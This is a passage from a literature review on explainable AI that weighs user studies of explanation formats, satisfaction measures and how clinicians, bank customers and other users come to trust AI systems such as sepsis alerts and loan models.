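Expertise in a neighbouring field doesn't make technical explanations easy to follow. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) recruited specialists in EU data protection law who worked on explaining automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations meant for a customer who had been refused a loan.

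Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were a SHAP chart, a table of altered versions of the applicant that the model would have approved, and a pair of rules, one leading to refusal and one to approval.

The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. One protested "but I am a lawyer", and another had trouble despite having read "a paper or two" on the subject. The chart of the whole model did worst, partly because it contained nothing about the customer. The table of altered applicants seemed more useful because customers could use it to check that the bank had the right data. However, one expert could not see how it would help anyone detect discrimination. Opinions of the rules ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible".

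Some of these complaints apply to almost any reader. The experts wanted plain text beside the charts, and a customer would surely want the same. Other complaints came from the experts' legal work. The experts wanted a justification, or an account of why the bank's reasons were lawful and appropriate, because someone contesting a decision has to argue about that. A customer who only wants to reapply doesn't need one. Different users may therefore all need plain language, even where they need different content.

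Nine experts are too few to rank the methods. No customers took part, so the experts were guessing what an average customer would understand, and one doubted that there is an average customer.

### How the decision and the person change preferences

Two kinds of explanation have become popular in XAI because people often use them with each other. A contrastive explanation compares the result with a different one, while a selective explanation gives only the few causes that matter most. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested both kinds in a 2022 survey of 698 people in the United States.

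Each participant read about one of six AI decisions: a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, good or bad medical news, or a good or bad film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of that decision. One, the complete explanation, listed every cause. Three contrastive explanations compared the person with a hypothetical version of themselves, with their own past, or with someone who got the opposite result. The last two described other people who got the same result.

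Overall, the complete explanation came first for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust, although participants found it harder to pick out its important information. For the refused loan, however, they preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. For the late arrival, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. These differences make sense because a refused applicant wants to know what would have led to approval, while a driver wants to know what was different about that day's journey.

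People also disagreed about comparisons. In their written comments, 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people, 14 disliked being compared with others in general, and 13 wanted no comparisons at all. A bank that explains a refusal by describing a successful applicant will please some customers and annoy others.

Personal traits had weaker effects. More educated participants found the complete explanation easier to understand. Men were more likely to describe themselves as rational decision-makers, and younger people as avoiding decisions or depending on advice. The strongest of these links was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. These decision-making styles slightly affected how willing or able people felt to look into a decision. Knowledge of the software may also matter less than designers expect. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred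 Level of Detail* (2025), a survey of 58 software users, found no relationship between how well people knew an app and how much detail they wanted.

This suggests adapting an explanation to the decision before adapting it to the customer's personality. Adapting to personality would require a bank to collect more personal data, and some of Ahn and Alikhani's participants already objected to explanations that mentioned their age or gender. But the participants considered hypothetical decisions with no time limit, and a nurse responding to an alert might rank a complete explanation last.

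### The professional, the affected person and the supervisor

The table compares three roles across hospitals, banks, schools and courts. Few studies record how long people have to read an explanation, so several of the times are estimates.

| Role | Question asked | Time available | Use made of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional who decides | Nurse: what set off this alert? Loan officer: which facts lowered the score? Teacher: which criterion cost the marks? Judge: what is this risk score based on? | Moments on a ward; minutes for a loan or an essay; a short hearing for bail | Examine the patient; ask the applicant for more information; correct the mark; decide how much weight to give the score |
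| Affected person | Patient: does this change my options? Applicant: are the facts right, and what would have been enough? Student: did my teacher read this? Defendant: what counted against me? | One appointment for a patient; days or weeks for an applicant or student; perhaps only hours before a bail hearing | Consent to treatment; contest or reapply; ask for a second marking; challenge the score |
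| Supervisor | Hospital: does it work on our patients? Banking authority: who tested it, and who is accountable? University: are the marks biased? Court administration: which tasks is it fit for? | Weeks to years | Approve, restrict or withdraw the system |

In some ways the loan applicant has more in common with the defendant than with the loan officer, since the applicant and the defendant both need to see the recorded facts to spot errors. The supervisors all need evidence about many cases. On this evidence, the explanation users need seems to depend more on their role than on their sector.

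Within a role, the time available makes a large difference. The intensive care clinicians in Toronto had no time to study similar patients. In the loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 11 participants called similar cases an easy and fast way to compare applications. A loan application has a handful of figures that are easy to compare, while a critically ill patient has hundreds that keep changing. Experience also matters, since a senior intensive care nurse may act on a poorly explained alert when a junior colleague would hesitate. Even a single bank has several kinds of reader.

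Explanations for people in different roles can still draw on the same facts. A correct record of the inputs, the result and the main reasons would serve the loan officer, the applicant and an auditor, though each would want a different part of it. Drawing every explanation from that one record would also prevent the bank from giving them conflicting accounts.

### A short explanation with more detail on request

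The usual compromise is a layered explanation, which starts with a sentence or two and lets the reader open more detail. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes a typical plan for software that classifies reviews of healthcare. Users would first see a plain-language summary of the decision, then the parts of the review that influenced it, and finally a ranking of the factors. The researchers have not yet tested the design. One of the data protection experts also suggested layers, with a link to further detail for readers who wanted it.

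Layered explanations work well when users have different amounts of time. A nurse can read one line at the bedside and the rest after her round. Layering also spares people text they don't need. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied. Putting the simple part first may also help people learn. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites one study in which people benefited from seeing simplified feedback first, and another suggesting that people form a more accurate idea of a system if a general explanation comes before the details of individual cases.

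The first layer of an explanation can be too short for some users. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people used AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Six wanted a medium amount of detail, two wanted a lot and none wanted a short explanation. Scoring recordings is slow, careful work, so these users probably had more time to read than a nurse answering an alarm.

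A harder problem is that many people never look at the detailed explanations. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) interviewed people who had faced AI cyberattacks. One asked for both a simple explanation and a fuller one. The researchers had already provided both, with simple charts in one place and detailed versions in another, but no user connected the two. Several had not watched the explanatory videos. One did not want to know more "as long as I feel comfortable".

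For these users, the opening layer is the whole explanation, so it has to include anything that might change what they do. Suppose a bank refuses 50 applicants whose records show the wrong number of missed payments. The refusal letter gives the reason as "your credit history" and shows the number only if the applicant follows a link. If one applicant in five follows it, only about 10 of the 50 will see the mistake. Applicants who suspected an error would be more likely to look, but "your credit history" gives them little reason to suspect one. A letter that began "our records show 3 missed payments" would show the wrong number to all 50.

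Professionals may also skip the detail. The HIV clinician, for example, would probably read an explanation only after disagreeing with a prediction. Software could open the second layer automatically when the stakes are high or an important input is old, but if it did so too often, people would learn to close it without reading.

People also can't ask for information if they don't know it exists. Several of Schmude and colleagues' participants felt that they were missing something but couldn't say what. One asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" A button marked "more details" would not have helped them much. Links worded as questions, such as "Which facts did you use?" and "How do I correct a mistake?", might do better, because the participants asked many new questions once they had a list. Designers would have to write some of the answers, because no explanation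 method can produce information such as whom an applicant should call.

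## Whether explanations that satisfy people help them judge the AI

The explanation people find clearest may not be the one that best helps them notice mistakes, but few researchers test for both. A bank choosing between two refusal letters, for example, could ask customers which is clearer, and could also put mistakes in some of the letters and count how many customers notice. Of the 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, 11 measured satisfaction, 23 measured how well people did the task, and only 2 measured both.

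### What the explanation satisfaction scale asks

Hoffman and colleagues developed the explanation satisfaction scale, a common questionnaire for rating explanations. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight statements, which people rate on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table gives a paraphrase of each statement and a way a researcher could test whether it is true.

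| Statement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | Can the person predict its result for a new case? |
| The explanation is satisfactory | None, since this is purely an opinion |
| It has enough detail | Can the person do the task without asking for more? |
| It seems complete | Does it include every input that mattered? |
| It tells me how to use the model | Does the person use the model correctly? |
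| It is useful for my goals | Does the person decide better with it than without it? |
| It shows me how accurate the model is | Can the person estimate how often the model is wrong? |
| It lets me judge when to trust the model | Does the person accept right results and reject wrong ones? |

The scale records only the person's impression, and someone who finds an explanation complete usually can't know what it leaves out. People's ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment in which people rated their understanding of an AI lower after taking a test on it. One study in the healthcare review also found that people who are easily satisfied in general were more satisfied with the explanations.

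A high satisfaction score shows that readers did not find the explanation confusing or useless. A low score can be more informative if the researchers also ask readers what was wrong.

### Three explanations of one heart failure case

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, turned the scale into seven open questions and put them to 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed each participant a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. All participants saw its prediction for the same high-risk patient, with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals with altered blood values, and the output of Anchors. Anchors looks for an if-then rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever the other inputs are.

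Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which let them see quickly what mattered. Ten also said that the chart matched their view of the case. It showed the most weight on NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, and one cardiologist "would have guessed" the same. Seven participants were confused by the values or labels until the interviewer briefly explained them.

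Opinions on the counterfactuals were more divided. Some participants liked seeing how a change in one value would alter the risk, and six thought this could help them consider treatments. But six initially mistook the three alternatives for readings taken from the patient over time, and seven complained that the table took too long to read. Several worried that the table could lead to bad treatment. The internist pointed out that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly. A cardiologist feared that linking higher haemoglobin to lower risk might prompt somebody to give a transfusion, "which wouldn't be the right step".

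The rule from Anchors included only two blood values, and ten participants found it too superficial. "I already knew that," the internist said. The rule also gave the risk as between 67% and 100%, a range one cardiologist thought too broad for deciding which patient to see first. Ten participants ranked it last, but two ranked it first, and some thought such a short rule would suit a non-specialist or a letter to a family doctor.

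The low ranking is understandable, but unlike the SHAP chart, the rule implies that the other five blood values hardly affect the prediction for patients who meet both conditions. A doctor who thought one of those five was decisive for this patient would have good reason to doubt the model. People may undervalue short explanations in general. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people felt that an event was not fully explained until they had heard all the obvious causes, even when some were false.

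Nine participants spoke positively about what they learned from the SHAP chart about the prediction's accuracy, and eleven about how it helped them recognise when to trust the model. But a SHAP chart doesn't show how often a model is right. The participants had seen only one case, and no prediction that they knew to be wrong, so they probably meant that the prediction looked plausible.

An explanation that experts find plausible can both help and harm their judgment. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which some radiologists saw heat maps highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI. They made more accurate diagnoses than radiologists who didn't see the maps, but they overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

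### Five credit decisions, three of them wrong

Researchers at the FCA measured both what people thought of an explanation and how well they judged the AI's decisions. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and showed each of them five invented credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, read the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, and then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for each right answer.

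The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four types of explanation:

- **All data:** six facts available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact, but nothing about which facts counted.
- **Key factors:** only the facts that the algorithm considered, with the importance of each and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- **Combined:** the key factors, with averages and sources added.
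- **Combined with rule:** the same again, with the exact rule behind the decision.

One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored favourable facts, such as the applicant's income of £180,000. In the last, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

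The table gives percentages for the all-data group and, for the other groups, the difference from it in percentage points.

| | All data | Key factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the wrong data entry | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
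| Challenged the reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the neglect of relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Called the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

When the algorithm left out the income of £280,000, only about 31% of the people who saw the rule challenged the refusal, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet about 78% of the same group called the information sufficient, the highest share of any group.

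People who saw the rule were worse at recognising when the algorithm had decided badly, even though they knew more about how it decided. About 85% of them could name the factor that mattered most to the algorithm, compared with 67% of the all-data group.

The researchers offer two hypotheses, though they did not design the experiment to test either. One is that errors are easier to notice when there is less to read. This could explain why people with the shorter lists of key factors were slightly better at spotting the false debt record. If so, the advantage might disappear with an algorithm that considers dozens of facts. The other is that people who see an algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic, and forget to ask whether the logic makes sense. Adding the rule to the combined explanation did reduce challenges by 12 points when the algorithm relied on one fact. It reduced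 them by only 5 points when the algorithm neglected relevant facts, so most of the 20-point fall in that case must have come from other differences between the explanations.

The wording may also have helped the all-data group. Its notice, reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), said that the algorithm did not always consider all the information in the table, which is a useful hint for anyone looking for a neglected fact. Everybody could find the applicant's income among the personal details, but only the all-data notice repeated it next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000.

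No group saw all six facts with a note of which ones the AI had considered. An entry such as "annual income £280,000: not considered" might have exposed the error better than any of the four explanations. The experiment therefore does not rule out that people need more complete reasons rather than fewer.

Every group also got an explanation, because the researchers thought it would not be very informative to have people judge a decision knowing nothing about how the bank had made it. So we can't tell whether any of the four explanations was better than none. The all-data notice comes closest to giving no reasons, since it lists facts without showing which ones mattered, and the people who saw it made the best judgements overall.

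The people who accepted a "wrong" refusal may also not all have been mistaken. The researchers called a refusal wrong if they predicted that the applicant would not miss a payment, but a cautious person might still refuse a high earner with a debt collection account. This applies equally to all four groups, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. The all-data group doesn't seem to have challenged refusals indiscriminately, since 94% accepted the correct one. But that case was easy, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit.

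### Ten studies of clinicians' trust

Members of the public may have struggled because they know little about credit risk. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies, up to March 2023, of how explanations affect the trust of clinicians, who know their field. Five reported that trust rose, two found that it could rise or fall depending on the explanation, two found no effect, and one reached no conclusion. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

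Some of the increases in trust were only self-reported by clinicians. In one study, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. This is close to a satisfaction rating and doesn't show whether the AI deserved the extra trust. None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

Two of the studies also looked at decisions, with different results. In one, 41 practitioners considered chemotherapy recommendations. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

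The other study tested 223 physicians on X-rays, with or without marks showing what the advice was based on. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine made more accurate diagnoses with the marks, while radiologists showed no clear benefit. Neither group became more confident in its diagnoses, so an explanation can improve decisions without making people feel surer. The credit rule, by contrast, made people more confident and less accurate. The marks probably showed the non-specialists where to look, which radiologists already know. The improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The study's title attributes it to correct advice, so the result doesn't show that explanations help doctors catch an AI's mistakes.

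### Newer experiments on satisfaction and decisions

Shymanski and colleagues compared useful explanations with empty ones. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age, between 62 and 70, for invented people to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. The participants practised on ten cases, then took a test of ten more without help. During practice, one group received useful explanations, for example that a person with a long life expectancy should wait because the monthly payments would be larger. Another group was told only that starting at 70 would pay the most. A third group saw the right answers without explanation.

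In the test, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had received empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had received none. Yet the two groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. The evidence that useful explanations helped more than empty ones is fairly convincing. It is less certain that they helped more than no explanation, because that difference was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the size of their errors.

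The satisfaction result is weaker than it looks, because only one of the three statements behind it was about the AI's explanations. The other two were about enjoying the AI. People who made smaller errors did, however, give higher ratings to the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error) and to how much the explanations had helped them (−0.32). This suggests that specific questions about help are better than general ones about satisfaction. But participants may have worked out how much the practice had helped from their test results, because they saw their error after every answer, feedback that a loan applicant or a ward nurse rarely gets.

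The AI's answers in this experiment were always right, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule it. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 179 people four loan applications with an AI's predictions, two right and two wrong. Participants made a decision, saw an explanation and then decided again. Each person saw one type of explanation: a feature attribution, a rule or a counterfactual. The researchers told half the participants that the AI was 96% accurate and the other half 63%, although the model was the same for both groups.

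People liked the rules best. Those who believed that the AI was 63% accurate rated them 3.61 out of 5, and those who believed a higher figure rated them 3.80, but the rules did not significantly improve either group's decisions. Counterfactuals got the lowest ratings, 3.19 and 3.41, but were the only type of explanation that significantly improved decisions. Most of the improvement came from the 63% group, whose correct decisions rose from 2.39 to 2.84 out of 4, compared with a rise from 1.70 to 1.85 in the other group. Chae and colleagues suggest that people in the 63% group examined the explanations more critically because they expected mistakes.

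The published averages for this group can't all be right. After the explanation, its members reportedly agreed with the AI in an average of 3.48 of the 4 cases. Only two of the AI's predictions were right, so people who agreed that often must have accepted some wrong ones and could have made at most 2.52 correct decisions on average. The reported average of 2.84 is impossible unless the agreement figure is wrong. The data should be checked before a bank relies on this finding.

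A similar experiment gives it some support. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people each judged eight loan applications, three of which the AI got wrong. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, but they made more correct decisions with an AI and counterfactuals than people did without an AI (p = 0.015). This result isn't significant either, because the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 to account for testing several hypotheses.

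Domnich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust without making people significantly more accurate. In another, counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the AI's decisions but did not reliably raise confidence or trust. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps, though there seems to be no general rule that people dislike explanations that help them.

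Domnich and colleagues also examined what makes counterfactuals satisfying, using 206 people's ratings of 30 examples. Satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people believed it would bring the promised result. Both criteria are sensible, but a reader can't confirm that the change would bring that result. The invented applicant who changed jobs to earn £12,000 more might well have given the bank's advice the highest rating, even though following it would have lowered her score.

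Explanations seem to help most when they teach people something new about the task. The pension explanations taught novices why a long life makes waiting worthwhile, and the marks on the X-rays showed non-specialists where to look. The credit rule taught people about the algorithm, but nothing about who repays a loan. They had to think about the borrower to see that the algorithm was wrong to ignore an income of £280,000, and the rule may have distracted them from that. In the predictive policing experiment, too, explanations described the system's reasoning without improving people's judgement of it.

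### In defence of satisfying people

An explanation that works well in an experiment may do little good on a ward, because participants have little choice but to look at it, whereas busy clinicians can ignore it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study in which physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or irrelevant, or that delayed a decision. Suppose one explanation helps its readers catch 40% of an AI's errors, but only 30% of clinicians read it. Another helps its readers catch 20%, and 80% read it. If those who don't read the explanation catch no errors, clinicians overall would catch 12% of the errors with the first explanation and 16% with the second.

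This is a good argument for making explanations pleasant to read only if they help the people who read them. The credit rule made its readers worse at judging wrong decisions, so persuading more customers to read it would do more harm. Designers could use satisfaction to discard explanations that people are likely to ignore, then test whether the rest improve decisions. Asking people what they think also reveals why an explanation fails. Haas and colleagues learned this way that six of their participants had mistaken three alternatives for a series of readings, which they could not have learned from an accuracy score.

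Another defence of explanations, similar to the due process argument, is that people may be owed reasons even if these don't improve their judgement. It would be odd for a bank to withhold its reasons for refusing a loan because the average customer is bad at finding flaws in them. An applicant can also show the reasons to an adviser who is better at spotting flaws. The credit experiment doesn't count against this argument, since it tested only how well people could judge a decision by themselves.

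But if people are owed reasons, those reasons should be true, and a satisfaction score can't show whether people received true ones. The empty pension explanations left people as satisfied with the AI as the useful ones did. A bank that wrote only "your application did not meet our criteria" would not have given the applicant a reason, even if every customer said they were satisfied with the letter.

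In the UK, the FCA says its Consumer Duty requires firms such as banks to meet customers' information needs and, where appropriate, to test their communications, although its rules don't directly address the explainability of AI. These tests can mislead if customers are asked only whether the information is sufficient. A bank that tested the four credit notices this way would have chosen the one with the rule, which produced the most wrong judgements.

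## Whether explanation or experience builds lasting trust

Experiments on explanations usually end after a session or two, but a nurse may work with the same AI alert system for years. She might come to trust it because she understands how it reaches its results, because it has been right about her own patients, or because people or institutions she respects vouch for it.

These accounts lead to different predictions. If understanding matters most, a good explanation should win her trust on the first day. If performance matters most, her trust should rise and fall with the results she sees, even if nobody explains them. If trust depends on who vouches for the alert, it should spread through a department before most people there have used the alert much.

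People rarely name only explanation or only experience when researchers ask what builds their trust. Most of the clinicians Darla and colleagues surveyed in Atlanta said understanding AI increases their trust. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a senior cardiologist wanted an AI to "prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital", and participants also wanted their institution to endorse it. People's behavior as they get to know a system is better evidence than their stated preferences.

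### How Danish psychologists decided to rely on a model

The most detailed account of the early steps comes from the Danish online clinic where Kelly and colleagues interviewed five psychologists as they tried out a model on four invented patients. The model takes eight background facts about a patient and the patient's answers to six questionnaires, and gives a probability for each of the clinic's four treatments.

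The psychologists already hoped that AI would speed up routine screening. As they used the model, they tried to make sense of its reasoning, then weighed the risk of relying on it, and then decided under what conditions they would. Kelly and colleagues call this a "trust journey", but acknowledge that their interview questions may have shaped it, since they covered similar topics in a similar order.

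The display of uncertainty helped most. For each treatment, the screen showed the spread of the model's results as a rounded shape, thickest where most results fell. The psychologists understood the shapes, even though they kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" after the interviewer had defined them. One said that if the shapes for two treatments overlapped too much, the whole team should review the case.

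The screen also listed the facts for and against each treatment, much as a psychologist would weigh them. One invented patient was afraid of bridges but had low scores on the questionnaires. Several psychologists found him hard to assess until the explanation showed that he had answered yes to a question about having a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that," one said. Because they could check that answer in the record, the explanation gave them a better reason for trust than a chart that merely looks sensible.

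These lists were easier to follow because the model first combines the answers to each questionnaire into one score, similar to the totals the psychologists use every day. The explanations worked less well when they cited background facts with no obvious connection to the treatment. One psychologist complained that such an explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important".

The psychologists' trust also grew because the model's output matched their own judgment. One trusted it more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", then wondered whether both might be wrong. That doubt was sensible. The model had learned from the treatments that the clinic's psychologists chose for 1,068 earlier patients, so its output would tend to match their judgment even if those choices had not been the best ones. Once the psychologists trusted the model, a disagreement led them to compare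 its reasons with their own, but not to abandon it.

The psychologists' trust stayed limited to low-risk screening because the model lacked information they considered essential. It could not read what patients had written in their own words, which might mention suicidal thoughts or show that a patient had applied for the wrong treatment. It also didn't show how severe an illness was. The psychologists would let it send clear cases to an interview, since a mistaken invitation would waste only an hour. They would not let it make a diagnosis or reject anyone, because a mistaken rejection could deny someone treatment. One psychologist pointed out that a mistaken invitation is also hard on patients, who talk about their problems for an hour before hearing that the clinic can't help.

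The researchers did not tell the psychologists how accurate the model was. On patients it had not seen before, it matched the clinic's choice about 79% of the time, averaged across the four treatments. The psychologists had come to trust it without knowing that roughly one prediction in five would differ from their colleagues' decisions. They said that using it in future would depend on evidence that it worked, and they wanted evaluation to continue. An accuracy figure measured at launch would not show whether the model later became less accurate as different patients applied.

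### Growing familiarity among hospital shift planners

A few hours with a system can make people more confident without showing them whether it works. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts, and four were nurses. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days, and suggested changes to the shift plan.

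Each participant used three versions of the forecast. One showed a plain line, another added a shaded band for uncertainty, and a third also compared last month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants then considered six suggested changes with a short reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six with no reason.

| What participants saw | Confidence in their decisions (1–7) | Trust questionnaire |
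|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Forecast and uncertainty band | 3.94 | 4.80 |
| Forecast, band and past performance | 4.44 | 5.00 |
| Suggestions without reasons | 5.69 | 5.35 |
| Suggestions with reasons | 5.75 | 5.32 |

The only significant difference in the table is that the uncertainty band lowered confidence compared with the plain forecast. Reasons did not significantly change trust or confidence, and people accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without them. Yet most participants spoke well of the reasons, and several said they increased their trust. If the researchers had only interviewed participants, they might have concluded that reasons made a real difference.

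Some participants grew more confident as they went on. One said, "by the third time, I was already feeling a little more confident", and another came to understand suggestions that had been confusing at first. But nobody had waited 30 days to see whether the forecasts came true, so they had become familiar with the software without seeing how well it performed. Their confidence was also not significantly related to how well they read the forecasts. Rollwagen and colleagues warn that growing familiarity could lead to overtrust, and one participant already said, "I'm not skeptical at all".

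Participants, who wore eye-tracking glasses, also spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the shift plan itself when the suggestions came with reasons (a median of 64% instead of 71%). Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons may have reassured people instead of helping them check. Some drop was likely anyway, since the reasons gave people more to read.

### Sepsis alerts that clinicians trusted without understanding

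Interviews with people who use a system at work are better evidence of lasting trust, because those people have seen real results. Two early sets of interviews were about alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, studied Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. The system showed each emergency patient's risk level with no explanation. Specialist nurses monitored the risk levels on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. Starting four months after the launch, the researchers interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors.

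The nurses thought Sepsis Watch was accurate and had improved care, partly because the team that introduced it had given them data on its success. The doctors were less convinced. One knew of at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Another found that calls added nothing because they tended to come an hour after the doctor had ordered blood cultures, a common test for infection. Several doctors wanted to know about cases they had missed but the model had detected.

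Neither the doctors nor the nurses understood the model, so understanding can't explain why their trust differed. They may have trusted it differently because they saw different evidence. A doctor remembers the patient who collapsed without warning, while a nurse who works from the model's list may never hear about that patient. The nurses also ran the programme, and three of the eight had helped develop it, so they had more reason to think well of it.

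*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital that had used another sepsis alert, TREWS, for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked whether readings had passed fixed limits. They did not expect knowing its logic in a particular case to change their decisions.

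The clinicians had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, reading about how its developers had tested it, and hearing a colleague or head of department recommend it. They could also question the developers. One clinician wanted to know the motives behind the tool because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool".

These interviews are good evidence that clinicians can trust a system without understanding it, but weaker evidence that they don't need reasons. TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble appeared, so clinicians could confirm the problem at the bedside. They also had too little time to open the screen showing which inputs mattered most. Henry and colleagues say that staff at this hospital may have been unusually receptive.

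Clinicians can also trust a system that is often wrong. When staff at five hospitals later assessed TREWS alerts, they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of cases. But the hospital's previous alert had irritated people because it kept repeating, and at other hospitals fewer than 20% of patients flagged by similar alerts had sepsis. Experience seems to build trust partly because people compare a new system with what they used before.

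The interviews also suggest that the three accounts depend on one another. A recommendation may persuade a doctor to try a system, but it only passes on someone else's trust. If the head of department recommends a system after seeing only the supplier's brochure, everyone who follows that advice is relying on the brochure. Reasons may matter most at the start, as Rahman and colleagues concluded from their intensive care interviews, because a new user has no results to go on.

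### Early errors in Brisbane and rising use in Kenya

First impressions can do lasting damage. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) followed a hospital in Brisbane, Australia, that introduced software to highlight possible problems on chest scans. They held 16 interviews before the launch, 9 during the eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after it. A regulator had approved the software, and four of the hospital's radiologists had tried and liked it.

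Radiologists were curious at first, but the software produced many false findings and extra images. A trainee called it "Just a splatter approach", and a senior radiologist compared it to a trainee with "clever ideas, but they're all wrong". Training was also poor. One trainee recalled a single meeting to announce the software, and a radiographer said that most radiographers had never heard about the launch. A year later, some radiologists used the software as a second check after writing their own reports, while others ignored it.

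Naicker and colleagues conclude that mistrust persisted even after the software improved, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the later interviews, participants still reported problems with accuracy, reliability and speed, and one radiologist complained that the software had circled faeces in a patient's bowel, so some of the mistrust was probably deserved. Most participants gave only one interview, so the researchers could rarely follow one person's opinion over time.

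If early errors do stay in people's minds, luck will affect who trusts a system. With a system that is right in 80% of cases, about one user in three will see no errors in the first five results, and about one in four will see at least two. These two groups may form opposite opinions of the same software.

Sixteen private clinics in and around Nairobi had a better experience. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied their use of AI Consult, which sends a patient's record to the language model GPT-4 when a clinician presses a button and returns advice. Between February and September 2024, the share of visits in which clinicians used it rose from 4% to 47%.

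The researchers also spoke to 42 staff. Seven described early doubts or fears, including the fear that AI would replace them. Staff said that training, support from colleagues and improvements in usability changed their minds. The researchers report that the tool changed little during those months, apart from a new option that few people used, so more accurate advice seems unlikely to explain much of the rise.

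AI Consult still made mistakes that undermined trust. It recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya, departed from national guidelines and once mistook a cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians could catch these errors because they knew local practice. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 31% of all responses, and anyone who distrusted the tool could skip the rating. The study did not measure whether patients did better, so it can't show whether the growing trust was deserved.

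The training differed greatly between Brisbane and Nairobi, but so did the way clinicians received the advice. The Kenyan clinicians asked for it when they wanted it, often for a difficult case. The Australian software marked scans automatically, and one radiologist felt legally obliged to review anything on the screen. Every false finding therefore took time to review, which probably made the errors harder to forgive.

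Colleagues can also teach each other how to get good results from a system. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of software that writes up medical consultations, one clinician credited a group's success to informatics experts in the group who had shown the other members how to use it. Such teaching can make a system more useful as well as more trusted, whereas an endorsement can only increase trust.

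### How trust is lost and repaired

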